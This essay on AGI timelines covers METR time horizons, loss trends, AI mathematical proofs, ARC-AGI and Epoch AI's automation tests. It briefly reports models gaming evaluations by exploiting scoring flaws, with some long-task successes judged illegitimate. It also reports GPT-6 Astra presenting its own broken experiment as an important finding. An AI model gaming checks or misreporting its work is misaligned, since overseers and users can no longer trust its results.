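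OpenAI's own figures show that a small change in a model's loss can make a large difference to what it can do. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's models on computer code they had not seen in training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). At those losses, the models typically gave the correct next fragment of code a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%. Few people would guess from the last two numbers alone that one model could write passable essays and the other could do new mathematics.

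### Progress without better prediction

Much of the recent improvement doesn't appear in the loss. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Mowshowitz notes that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. For most of that period, the company was improving its models by means other than lowering the loss.

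Reinforcement learning was the most important of these, especially in mathematics and coding, where a program can grade the attempts. It strengthens habits such as checking a result or abandoning a failed approach. Kaplan, who measured the 2020 scaling law and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss leaves out this whole stage of training.

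Developers can also get better answers from a trained model by letting it work on a hard problem for hours or try several approaches and keep the best. More computation at answer time can therefore partly substitute for a larger model.

These changes arrived together in 2024, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up at about that time on three of the four measures it examined. The fourth measure came from WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code for unusual machine learning problems, without outside tools. It showed no acceleration, possibly because recent training has not focused on working under such tight limits. This exception suggests that the new methods improved some kinds of work much more than others.

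Several sources of progress make the third premise more plausible, because one can continue if another stalls. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* compares models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with equal pretraining loss, scores on Epoch AI's capability index rose 52% as fast as for the best open models overall, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%. If the same is true of the leading closed models, which Ivanov does not assume, progress would continue at about half speed even if pretraining stopped improving.

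However, some of these gains may be temporary. Labs could multiply their spending on reinforcement learning quickly while it was a small part of the training budget. Once this spending takes up a large part, it can grow no faster than the budget.

The blogger nostalgebraist made a related argument in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* in late 2026. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did about a year later, but each company then continued at a steady pace. This looks more like two labs adopting the same technique at different times than like continuous acceleration. Others attribute Anthropic's speed-up mainly to AI's help with its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) supports this explanation, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

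### METR's time horizons

The best-known trend comes from METR, which ran the coding trial described earlier. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. Engineers and businesspeople often share METR's graph of the trend as evidence that AI may soon replace many knowledge workers.

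Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method. They gave people with relevant expertise a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering and research, and timed them. The human time for a task was the average over the people who succeeded. AI agents then attempted the same tasks, and METR fitted a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

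Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half, so a model with a "50% time horizon" of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model itself may need much more or much less time.

METR revised its tests in January 2026, increasing the number of tasks from 170 to 228, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more. These are some of the estimates, nearly all from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is later and comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

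| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 2 to 7 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | about 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | about 3 to 12 hours |
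| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | |

By October 2026 METR judged that some models probably had a 50% horizon, the length of task they complete half the time, of 16 hours or more, according to Metavert. METR gave only a minimum because it had too few tasks long enough for the models to fail. Their 80% horizon was only three to four hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented a further revision that November. The revision added much longer tasks and showed some abilities still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

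From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. Since 2023 it has doubled about every four months (129 days, with an interval of 104 to 158 days).

The estimates for individual models are less certain than the graph suggests. As of January, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the other times. Models also cheat, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. According to Metavert, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate.

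*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much errors in the human completion times matter. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Counting the people who tried a task and failed, whom METR's averages ignore, would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all models alike shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope.

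The choice of tasks affects the slope more. For the period since 2023, METR's old task set gave a doubling time of 165 days and its new set gave 131 days, mainly because older models did worse on the new tasks and newer models did better. ErnestScribbler also argues that if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true doubling time would differ from the estimate. The public data can't show whether this happened.

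### Extending the line

Forecasters often ask when the horizon will reach 167 hours, roughly a month of full-time work. Reaching that from eight hours takes about 4.4 doublings, which is 31 months at the old rate of seven months per doubling, or 18 months at four months per doubling.

The current figures give earlier dates than either calculation would have given a year ago:

| Starting point | Doublings needed | Time at 129 days per doubling | Date reached |
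|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours, February 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 3.8 | 16 months | June 2027 |
| 16 hours, October 2026 (METR's minimum) | 3.4 | 14 months | December 2027 |
| 3.5 hours at 80% success, October 2026 | 5.6 | 24 months | Autumn 2028 |

The second row is deliberately cautious, since it uses METR's minimum as the actual value and counts from October, after the models came out. The third row matters more to an employer, because few would accept a worker who fails half the time. It assumes that the 80% horizon will keep growing as fast as the 50% horizon, as it has so far.

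Large errors in the starting point make little difference to the projected dates. If every horizon were overstated by a factor of 2.3, the dates would be only about five months later. The doubling time matters much more over a long period, and it has already changed once.

So far the trend has changed in the direction that favours early dates. Early in 2026 a METR researcher wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the trend up to 2025 implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. The researcher's own month-old forecasts already looked much too conservative, and Claude Opus 4.6 soon reached a horizon more than half that long. The next change may not be in the same direction. If exponential growth in ability depends on exponential growth in spending, it must slow when spending growth slows, unless better methods make up the difference.

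### The mathematical results of 2026

AI's results in mathematics changed more opinions in 2026 than any graph did. For Tier 4, the hardest level of Epoch AI's FrontierMath, professional mathematicians wrote problems that resemble short research projects but have answers a computer can check. The best model solved about 5% of them when the tier launched in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, meaning too easy to distinguish between the best models.

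Results on famous open problems are harder to dismiss than FrontierMath scores, because nobody had the answers, whereas OpenAI had helped to pay for FrontierMath and had seen many of the original problems. On 18 October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a question from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles two other central conjectures of mathematical analysis in every dimension, including the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room is needed to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had settled the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions only the year before. By 19 October the proof was in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

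The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. As the disagreement between Gary Marcus and Levent Alpöge showed, the proof is better evidence of what an AI can do with a mathematician than of what it can do alone.

These results disprove the once common claim that language models can only recombine what people have already worked out. They also show that forecasts based on a graph of test scores can be far too pessimistic. Someone who saw the 5% score in July 2025 would have had little reason to expect major proofs 15 months later.

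Success in mathematics is limited evidence that AGI is near, because mathematics is unusually well suited to reinforcement learning. A computer can check an answer or a formal proof quickly, so a model can practise millions of times without acting in the outside world. A manager deciding whether to close a factory, by contrast, gets one attempt and may not learn for years whether the decision was right. Success in mathematics would support an early date for AGI much more strongly if the same methods worked as well where feedback is slow or ambiguous.

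### A sudden fall in loss

In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to Pachocki's measurements of the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, 7.1 times as fast.

Under a standard scaling law, we would expect the opposite. In the earlier example, each tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by less than the one before (0.33, then 0.29, then 0.26). A sevenfold acceleration therefore requires much faster growth in compute, much better methods, or both.

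Pachocki argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that progress in prediction is the key to understanding progress in AI generally. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Reaching that range from 0.76 would take roughly five months at the new rate and about three years at the old one.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a less dramatic explanation, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then caught up. Greg Brockman had described the model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human research and used computing capacity it already had. The new rate would last only until the backlog ran out. This explanation fits the long flat stretch from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2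 well, and a straight line fitted to less than a year of data can't rule it out.

The measurement may also be flawed. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of the graph is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the sample of unseen code is small. OpenAI also changed how its models split text into fragments after GPT-4, which can alter the loss without any change in ability.

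Two broader measures of ability, Epoch AI's index and METR's own, showed no matching break from their earlier trends, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). In a research note of 5 December 2026, METR hypothesized that models differ in how well they turn additional output into better answers, so a model that gets better at prediction may not immediately get better at solving problems. Until someone confirms this, the fall in loss is good evidence that pretraining can still yield improvements, but much weaker evidence that general ability is accelerating.

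### Long tasks and long jobs

Even a reliable trend supports an early date for AGI only if the tests resemble the work people do. *Beyond the AI hype*, published in early 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, describes a dispute over whether they do, which is older than the current models. Critics had pointed out that passing the bar exam doesn't show that an AI can practise law, because lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. In response, the paper cites direct comparisons, including a study in which AI alone correctly diagnosed 90% of cases from written reports, while unaided doctors correctly diagnosed 74%. But a written case report also resembles an exam question, because someone has already examined the patient and decided which facts to record.

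METR's tasks have a similar limitation. Each has a clear goal and needs little knowledge of any particular workplace, and a program can score most of them. A month in a real job includes finding out what a client wants, remembering why colleagues rejected an idea last week and noticing that the goal has changed. A model with a 167-hour horizon could complete half of a set of long, self-contained projects and still be unable to do that job. METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations, a more open-ended task, and considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America.

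Automatic scoring also overstates success on ordinary software work. METR's *Notes* describe a March 2026 study of code changes that recent AI agents had written for real software projects. All of the changes passed the automated tests, but the projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) takes this objection furthest. It compares time horizons projected from METR's data with how well AI agents did on research work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's.

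By itself, a gap of that size would only delay the dates that the trend argument predicts. If real work is always 33 times harder than the tests, AI needs five more doublings to reach any given level, which adds about 21 months at the current rate. Naam's more damaging claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the projections did. If that continued, the date for month-long jobs would keep getting later, however quickly test scores improved.

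The 80% threshold may exaggerate the problem, though. Suppose that a fifth of the tasks in a company are impossible for reasons unrelated to their length, such as a missing password or a mistaken request. No agent could then reliably exceed 80%, so even a very capable agent's 80% horizon would look tiny. Naam discusses this criticism in the essay, but the criticism is still a good reason to look at other thresholds too.

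At a success rate of around 50%, the internal record looks better. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents had completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That implies a 50% horizon of two or three hours, far below the 16 hours or more on METR's tests. But if success falls with task length about as steeply as it does in those tests, the horizon roughly tripled in seven months, which is close to the rate of growth METR found. This rough calculation covers one company over a short period in which the mix of tasks may have changed. Researchers tend to give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would make progress look slower than it was.

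## What do critics say current AI still lacks?

The case for an early date assumes that test scores track general ability. Critics name abilities that they think the scores miss and larger versions of today's models won't acquire. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents also thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. But several of the best-known objections date from that year, and the best models have changed a good deal since.

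### Learning after training

A new employee may be slow in the first week and useful by the third month, but a language model's weights normally stay fixed once its developer releases it. Anything the model learns later has to fit into its context window, the limited amount of text it can consider at once, or into notes that it saves and rereads. When the window fills, the software replaces older text with a summary, a step engineers call compaction.

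Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about ten years away, partly because language models don't retain what they learn from experience. He compared the context window to working memory. He suggested that people turn the day's experience into something more lasting while they sleep, and said language models have no equivalent.

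Developers can't simply leave the training running. The same weights serve every task, so changing them to improve one answer also disturbs others. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed this in 1989 with a small network that learned to add one to other numbers. When they taught it to add two, it lost most of what it had learned about adding one.

Epoch AI tested whether notes can make up for a model's fixed weights. An agent plays ten games of the opening section of Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based board game. Only the last two games count, so the agent can use the first eight to experiment. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported in July that scores stayed roughly flat however often the models played, far below the 20 out of 21 objectives that an experienced player had reached. The agents kept choosing similar decks,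 although the first eight games were an obvious chance to try different ones.

By the autumn, the models had begun to learn from practice. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* compares how a model scores when it plays ten games with how it scores when it plays only two and must score immediately. The difference, which measures the benefit of practice, was zero or negative in July. In October it was five objectives for Claude Opus 5.5 in one version of the test, and two or three for other leading models. The best models also began to beat the median of 13 people who had learned the game under similar conditions. Astra's scores first jumped because it worked out how to exploit one unusually powerful card, as the best human player had. Epoch AI then banned the card to measure broader learning.

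Models can therefore improve with practice, which weakens Karpathy's objection but doesn't remove it, because the gains are modest and depend on the quality of the notes. Generality Labs, a firm that Epoch AI hired to audit the test in July, found that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled them with irrelevant anecdotes. Optimists can reply that good notes may be enough, since companies already pass on much of what they know in writing. Notes should work well for a customer's delivery rules but less well for a sense of what the customer will like, which experienced employees also find hard to write down.

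Karpathy's view of coding agents changed a lot in four months. In the October interview, he said they had been little help with his own unusual project. In February 2026, he wrote that they basically didn't work before December and basically have worked since. But an agent that programs very well can still forget its users.

### Learning from few examples

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a rival company, told Patel in November 2025 that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He described two students of competitive programming. The first practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every standard technique, while the second practises for 100 hours and does almost as well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever thinks current models are like a more extreme version of the first student, which would explain why they can excel on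 tests but still make elementary mistakes at work.

A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained Llama 3, a 2024 language model, on about 15 trillion fragments of text, or some 11 trillion words, roughly 100,000 times as many as the child hears.

Sutskever concludes that people have a better learning method than current AI, because they quickly learn mathematics and programming, which are far too recent for evolution to have prepared us for. He accepts the common objection that evolution did most of a child's training in advance, but only for skills such as sight and movement, which our ancestors needed for millions of years. He estimated that a system that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.

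A better reply is that a developer pays only once to train a model on the 11 trillion words. An employer cares how much more data the finished model needs before it can do the next job. Sutskever offered no test of this, but François Chollet had been building one since 2019.

### Unfamiliar problems and ARC-AGI

In the first two versions of Chollet's ARC-AGI test, a system sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, replaced these puzzles with small turn-based games. ARC Prize designed them to test four abilities:

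- exploration: acting in order to get information
- modelling: turning observations into rules that predict what will happen next
- goal-setting: working out what counts as winning, with few rewards as guidance
- planning: finding a route to the goal and correcting it on the way

The games require only basic knowledge, such as the fact that objects persist, and people can solve all of them. To reward efficiency, ARC Prize scores each level a system completes by dividing the number of actions in a human baseline by the number the system used, then squaring the result. A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many earns 1%. At launch, every frontier model scored below 1%.

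The current scores depend heavily on the harness. The standard harness keeps only the model's own notes, while a "provider adapter" also keeps its reasoning. The figures below combine the results already described with those in Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
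| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, discounted OpenAI's result because of the gap between Astra's two scores. The title goes too far, because the lower score was also a record at the time. OpenAI had complained about the standard harness before Astra existed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that no frontier model on the official leaderboard got past the first level of one game, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when it could keep its reasoning.

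OpenAI has the stronger argument about reasoning, because the adapter contains no hints about the games and a human player also remembers why they made the last move. But the gap is also evidence about learning, because models do much worse when they must decide for themselves what is worth writing down, as Generality Labs noticed in the board game.

Smaller systems have advanced too. In this year's ARC Prize competition, whose entrants must work offline on limited hardware, the best score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% to 91%. The winning score on ARC-AGI-3 was 72.56%, which left a $700,000 grand prize unclaimed. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard, using an openly available model whose weights were not trained on the test games. Its agents try a few actions at a time and keep files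 of the rules they have confirmed and the ideas they have ruled out. But the system's designer chose that procedure, so a person deserves some of the credit for its good scientific habits.

Chollet's standard for AGI is more demanding than any one version of the test. In December 2024 he wrote that we will know AGI has arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. So far his team has always managed to create more, but each set has lasted less time than the one before. The original puzzles lasted about five years, ARC-AGI-2 less than two, and ARC-AGI-3 a little over five months before Astra nearly completed it with an adapter. In 2025 Chollet said he expected AGI in about five years, rather than the ten he had previously thought.

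Gary Marcus has long made a related objection. In experiments described in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), a network learned to copy binary numbers from examples that were all even and therefore ended in 0. Given an odd number, it still produced a 0 at the end. People who see a few examples grasp the rule "give back whatever you receive" and apply it to any number. Marcus concluded that a reliable system needs explicit symbols and rules in addition to statistical learning.

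Astra appears to build something like this for itself. ARC Prize found that it described each game in compact logical rules, with its own shorthand for the positions of objects and the effect of each control. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called this "extraordinarily vindicating" and the model a genuine advance. He may be right about what intelligence requires, but if Astra learned to do this through ordinary training, language models can develop the ability he thought they lacked. OpenAI has not explained the training in enough detail to establish whether it did.

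Marcus now asks how robust the ability is, and expects plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks. At the end of 2024, he and Miles Brundage made a bet on whether AI will manage at least eight of their ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing a Pulitzer-calibre book, making a Nobel-calibre discovery and converting arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check.

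Marcus's September count of zero completed tasks now looks harsh. In October OpenAI's models put a major new proof into checkable form within a day, although the task sets a higher standard by requiring this for "arbitrary" proofs. Another task is to master the basics of almost any new video game within hours. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Astra wins 35% of its games at the hardest setting of Slay the Spire 2, a strategy game released this year. Top human players win about 95%, but the bet requires only the basics. Marcus can lose on several of these tasks and still win the bet, because it also requires books and screenplays of prize-winning quality.

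### The physical world

Yann LeCun, who left Meta to found a company that pursues a different approach, thinks text is the wrong raw material for intelligence. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes deliver about two megabytes a second, they have delivered roughly 10¹⁴ bytes by then, about as much data as all the text in a large training run. LeCun thinks text mostly lacks what the child learns from this visual data about objects, weight and cause. But most of those bytes are redundant, since a room looks much the same from one second to the next, and children born blind also learn a great deal about the physical world.

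LeCun wants to build a world model, a system that predicts how a situation will change if it takes a given action. It can compare several actions before acting and choose the one whose predicted result is closest to its goal. His method predicts a simplified description of the next moment rather than every pixel, because most of that detail is unknowable. In June 2025 his former group at Meta released V-JEPA 2, which was trained on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot recordings. With it, robot arms in unfamiliar laboratories picked up and placed new objects in 65% to 80% of attempts. This is promising for so little robot data, but still far less reliable than a person.

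In 2022 he also told Lex Fridman that no text would teach a model that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would not know it. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly within about a year.

His argument about errors is more mathematical. If a model has a probability *e* of going wrong at each fragment of text, and never recovers, the probability that an answer of *n* fragments stays correct is:

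P(correct) = (1 – e)ⁿ

If each fragment of an answer has a 0.1% chance of being wrong and errors are permanent, a 1,000-fragment answer would be correct 37% of the time and a 5,000-fragment answer less than 1% of the time. But the best models now notice many of their mistakes and go back to fix them. Otherwise they could not complete half of METR's 16-hour tasks, which require far more than 5,000 fragments.

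LeCun's practical tests are harder to dismiss. He often points out that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours and that any ten-year-old can clear a dinner table without special training. Success in turn-based games is little evidence that AI can do either, because nothing in those games slips, bends or breaks. Optimists mostly reply by leaving physical work out of their definition of AGI, as Google DeepMind's 2023 grid and Musk's latest forecast both do. That is reasonable if the question is about office work, but it means "AGI" could arrive while AI still could not do a large share of the world's jobs.

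### Original ideas

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden defined a creative idea as one that is new, surprising and valuable. She distinguished an idea that is new only to the person who has it from one that nobody has had before. She described three ways of reaching a creative idea: combining familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, exploring what an existing set of rules permits, and changing the rules so that previously unthinkable ideas become possible.

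Thomas Wolf, co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argued in the March 2025 essay *The Einstein AI model* that language models resemble excellent students, who are good at answering other people's questions. Great scientists, he wrote, ask questions nobody had thought of, often by doubting what textbooks take for granted. He wanted tests of whether a model can challenge its own training data, pursue a bold idea from a slight hint, and ask a question that opens a new line of research.

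The mathematical proofs of 2026 count as creative by Boden's definition. They were new to everyone, they surprised specialists, and mathematicians had wanted them for decades. Calling them recombination is a weak objection, since human proofs also combine existing techniques, and Boden counts a sufficiently unexpected combination as one of three kinds of creativity.

Critics reply that a program can check mathematics, so a model can produce a huge number of attempts and discard the bad ones without much judgement about which ideas are promising. But automatic checking alone can't explain the results. If each step of an argument offers 100 options, a 20-step proof has 10⁴⁰ possible routes. Checking them all at a billion per second would take far longer than the age of the universe, so the model must be very good at choosing which routes to try.

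Wolf's objection still holds in a narrower form, because people chose the problems. Generations of mathematicians had built up reasons to care about the Riemann hypothesis before Claude helped to prove it. According to Faisal, the ARC Prize team similarly thinks that AI can now work exhaustively through open problems once somebody has formalised them. ARC-AGI-4, which the team hopes to release in early 2027, will test the ability to create new ideas, which the team calls the "invention gap". If most ordinary people fail the test too, it will still measure something valuable, but it will no longer fit Chollet's description of tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI.

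In February 2026 Demis Hassabis suggested training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. This would test whether the model can invent a new framework, which is Boden's third kind of creativity. But the surviving text from before 1911 is a tiny fraction of the text used to train modern models, so a failure might show only that the model had too little data.

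The evidence outside mathematics is mixed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, asked Fable 5.2 to do original academic research and describes the result as "actually interesting and useful". Mollick calls the model "jagged AGI", meaning its abilities are very uneven. Epoch AI, which gave models research to do for its own staff, was less impressed.

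### Can AI do the work of a small research institute?

Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and published the results on 17 November 2026. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the standard for the institute's employees on any task. People graded the work by hand against that standard, and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% while Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. The two models roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of general capability, so their index scores did not predict the large difference in their usefulness on these tasks.

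Mantell and Stewart describe 11 such tasks from an October round of the same project, in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of new studies. Each model received about as much background as a new employee, along with its own workspace and Google account, and had one attempt at each task without human help.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) warns against reading a score of 65% as two-thirds of the way to automation, because models may be earning the easier points. In one October task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too little text to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. Astra then presented the failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Anyone who relied on that report without checking it would have been worse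 off than with no report. Claude Fable 5.1 made a less dangerous mistake when it designed a graphic. It had plenty of examples of the institute's plain style, but it included so much information that the chart was unreadable.

The November study found similar weaknesses when models did research. They reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important results. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This last failure is a particular problem for developers because the obvious way to extend reinforcement learning to tasks without a right answer is to have a model grade the results, and a model with poor judgment would train other models to repeat its mistakes.

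The study may make AI look somewhat worse than it is. Human employees also hand in first drafts that need revision, and they get comments from colleagues before the final version. Before the October results, Epoch AI removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably, and the staff now partly automate that step. Removing tasks that models master helps keep the number of passes at zero. In the November study, two Claude models reached the level of a paid contractor at analysing a data centre, although they fell below the standard for employees.

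Scores are rising quickly, too. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 65% in October, so its successor gained 17 points within a month if the two rounds are comparable, while OpenAI's score did not move. Scores have also risen on the Remote Labor Index, which covers freelance jobs such as architecture, animation and audio editing. Human evaluators decide whether a paying client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as a professional's. The best agent passed on only 2.5% of projects when the index appeared, and Claude Fable 5 later passed on 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Fable 5 still failed about five projects in six.

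Both studies support the critics' objection that has held up best over the past year. Models now handle unfamiliar puzzles and have begun to learn from practice, but they still do much worse when a task has no definite answer and success depends on judgement. The optimists' best reply is the rate of improvement. In February 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to automate his own tasks. The AI failed all of them, but he still expected that to change by the end of the decade.

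### Distant AGI or slow effects?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that a computer can check and its performance on open-ended ones. But they call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They reject both the expectation that superintelligence will soon remake society and the defence of the status quo. Their main claim is that people and organisations will have to change before AI has most of its effects, and that this will determine how quickly those effects arrive more than the models' abilities will.

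An insurance claim might take ten days: four for analysis and six waiting for documents, signatures and a manager's approval. An AI that does the analysis instantly cuts the total to six days, and making the AI much more intelligent doesn't cut it further. To go faster, the company has to decide who may approve a claim without a manager and who is responsible when the decision is wrong. Regulators and courts may have to decide as well. Factories went through something similar with electricity. Many first replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor and gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned the buildings around many small motors.

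The claim that AGI is far away differs from the claim that its effects will be slow. The first is about what a system can do, so a good enough demonstration could refute it tomorrow. The second could be true even if Greg Brockman is right that AGI is already here. Slow effects would also explain how a model can prove famous theorems in the same year that most companies work much as they did before. People who cite slow economic change as evidence that AGI is distant confuse the two claims, as do people who expect an economic upheaval within months of a high test score.

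An optimist would answer that new companies can build themselves around agents from the start and take customers from existing ones, so existing companies don't all have to reorganise. New companies in insurance or medicine would still need licences and their clients' trust, but those in software would face fewer obstacles, so effects should come sooner there.

The argument that organisations are slow to change is weakest inside the frontier labs, where the people who would have to change how they work are building the models. If AI can take over much of AI research, the labs could improve their systems faster without waiting for anyone else to adopt them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take that possibility seriously but don't assume it would end in superintelligence. They want governments to reform institutions now, and they consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against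 AI's risks.

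## Does further progress need huge compute, human creativity and trial and error?

Automated AI research means AI systems doing some or all of the work of improving AI systems. People who expect AGI soon often expect this work to compound, with each model helping to build a better one. People with longer timelines often think that research depends on scarce chips for experiments and on human judgement about which ideas to test. If they are right, using AI systems as cheap researchers would help much less.

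If AI took over AI research, a fixed supply of chips could make progress slow down instead of speeding up. Suppose AI does all of a lab's research and takes a year to double its own research ability. Each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, because the easiest ideas are found first. If the AI now works twice as fast, the second doubling takes nine months and the third takes less than seven. But if the research also needs chips and their number is fixed, doubling the AI's ability might get only 1.4 times as much done. The second doubling would then take almost 13 months, and the third would take longer still.

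### The research cycle

Imagine a researcher who suspects that a model would learn more if it saw easy texts before hard ones. Finding out takes five steps, which then repeat:

1. Idea: state the hunch precisely enough that an experiment could refute it.
2. Code: change the training software so that it sorts texts by difficulty.
3. Experiment: train small models with and without the change, then larger ones, since a trick that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one.
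4. Reading the result: work out whether the difference comes from the new order, a bug or luck.
5. Choosing the next step: drop the idea, alter it or spend more compute on it.

Agents now do much of the work of coding and running experiments. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes agents as very good at fixing faults in the systems that run experiments. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, although it would probably have risen anyway because OpenAI had far more chips than in 2025.

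OpenAI sorted its agents' output using an Epoch AI scheme that divides AI research into six categories and more than sixty tasks. High-level planning made up a tiny share of the output. Counting text may understate that share, since a decision takes fewer words than a program. But OpenAI also writes that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Researchers interviewed two years earlier for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) had expected this division. They thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas.

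AI has made some progress on choosing the next step in research. Anthropic compared its models' choices during research sessions with the choices people had made. According to gentic.news, the best model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. But choosing the next step in a session is a much smaller decision than choosing what to study for the next six months.

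### A model of labour and compute

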